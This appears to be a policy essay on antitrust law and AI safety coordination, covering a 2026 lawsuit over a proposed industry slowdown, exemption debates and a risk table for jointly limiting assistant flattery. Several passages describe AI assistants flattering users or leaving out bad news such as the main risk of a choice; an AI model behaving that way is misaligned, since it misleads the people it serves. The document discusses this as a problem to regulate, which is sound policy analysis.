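On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on safety and slow the pace at which their models improve. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) publicly said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

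*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs oppose "collective restraint" but don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption. The claim fails without an agreement, and public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of one. But company lawyers will have noticed that endorsing a rival's proposal was enough to get a company sued.

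Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption.

The waiver has met with scepticism, although some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

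*AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports antitrust experts' views on whether companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that they need no exemption, though government guidance would help. The Chamber does not name the experts or count their answers, so this is a rough picture of opinion. One expert thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition.

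### How limiting flattery differs from slowing down

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause as one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

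An agreement on flattery would restrict one feature of assistants without reducing their number, delaying their release or raising their price, which makes the rule of reason more likely to apply. The companies would then need a good justification. They might make the obvious argument that users prefer flattery and competition forces companies to supply it, but this would be risky. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

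A better argument is that users can't see what an answer leaves out, so a common test would help competition work by giving them information they need to choose well. But this argument supports publishing the test results more strongly than agreeing on a limit, since informed users could decide for themselves how much flattery to accept.

The table gives rough estimates of the risk. They extend Felstead's reasoning about pauses to agreements he does not discuss.

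| What competitors agree to do | Antitrust risk | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared test | Low | Little, unless all train for the same test |
| Publish their results | Low, if they reveal no unreleased plans | Makes differences easier to see |
| Mention the main risk in at least 90% of answers | Moderate | Leaves tone free |
| Use the same default personality | High | Removes much of the choice |
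| Delay new models together | Highest | Delays new choices |

A statute already favours the first row. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead notes that the act covers testing prototypes and exchanging research, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they act. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

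Companies can reduce the risk further by not making promises to one another. Each could sign its own contract with the same independent auditor, which Felstead finds more defensible than a direct agreement, even for a pause. Each could also adopt a public standard because its customers demand it, as in the example with large employers. If a legislature imposed the limit, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

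### Would every assistant sound the same?

If companies follow a common rule, users may lose some of the variety that makes competition worth having. Felstead expects companies that cooperate on safety to keep competing on their different strengths. They could also do so under a shared limit on flattery if it applied only to the substance of answers, not their tone. For example, if two assistants each mentioned the main risk in 95 of 100 answers, one gently and the other bluntly, both would meet the limit and users could still choose between them.

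OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement within one company, with a small set of rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. For example, ChatGPT has a default against abuse, but it will generally insult users who ask it to as a joke. A shared rule could likewise let users ask for a pep talk while barring companies from turning on a permanent "pep talk mode" for everyone.

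The choice of test could still narrow the range of personalities. If every company trained on one of the measures that penalise tact, every assistant would become blunter. The harm would be greatest in places where people convey bad news indirectly. A fairer test would show an assistant's answer to 100 people from the user's culture and ask them to name the main risk. If 90 can name it, the assistant has told the user what she needs to know, whatever its tone.

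Shared rules can also spread a mistake. If one company makes its assistant too discouraging, users can switch to another, but not if a common standard pushes every assistant the same way. A standard should therefore set only a minimum and expire unless outside researchers find that it still helps. Users and small companies should also help write it, because large companies could otherwise choose tests that only they can afford. The Trump administration made a similar complaint when it called the proposed antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

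These costs have to be weighed against Zhang and colleagues' finding that competing models vary little even without an agreement. A minimum standard for facts would remove one real option, an assistant that hides bad news from people who haven't asked it to. Some users would miss it, though a voluntary agreement might not eliminate it, since the makers of companion chatbots have the least reason to sign.
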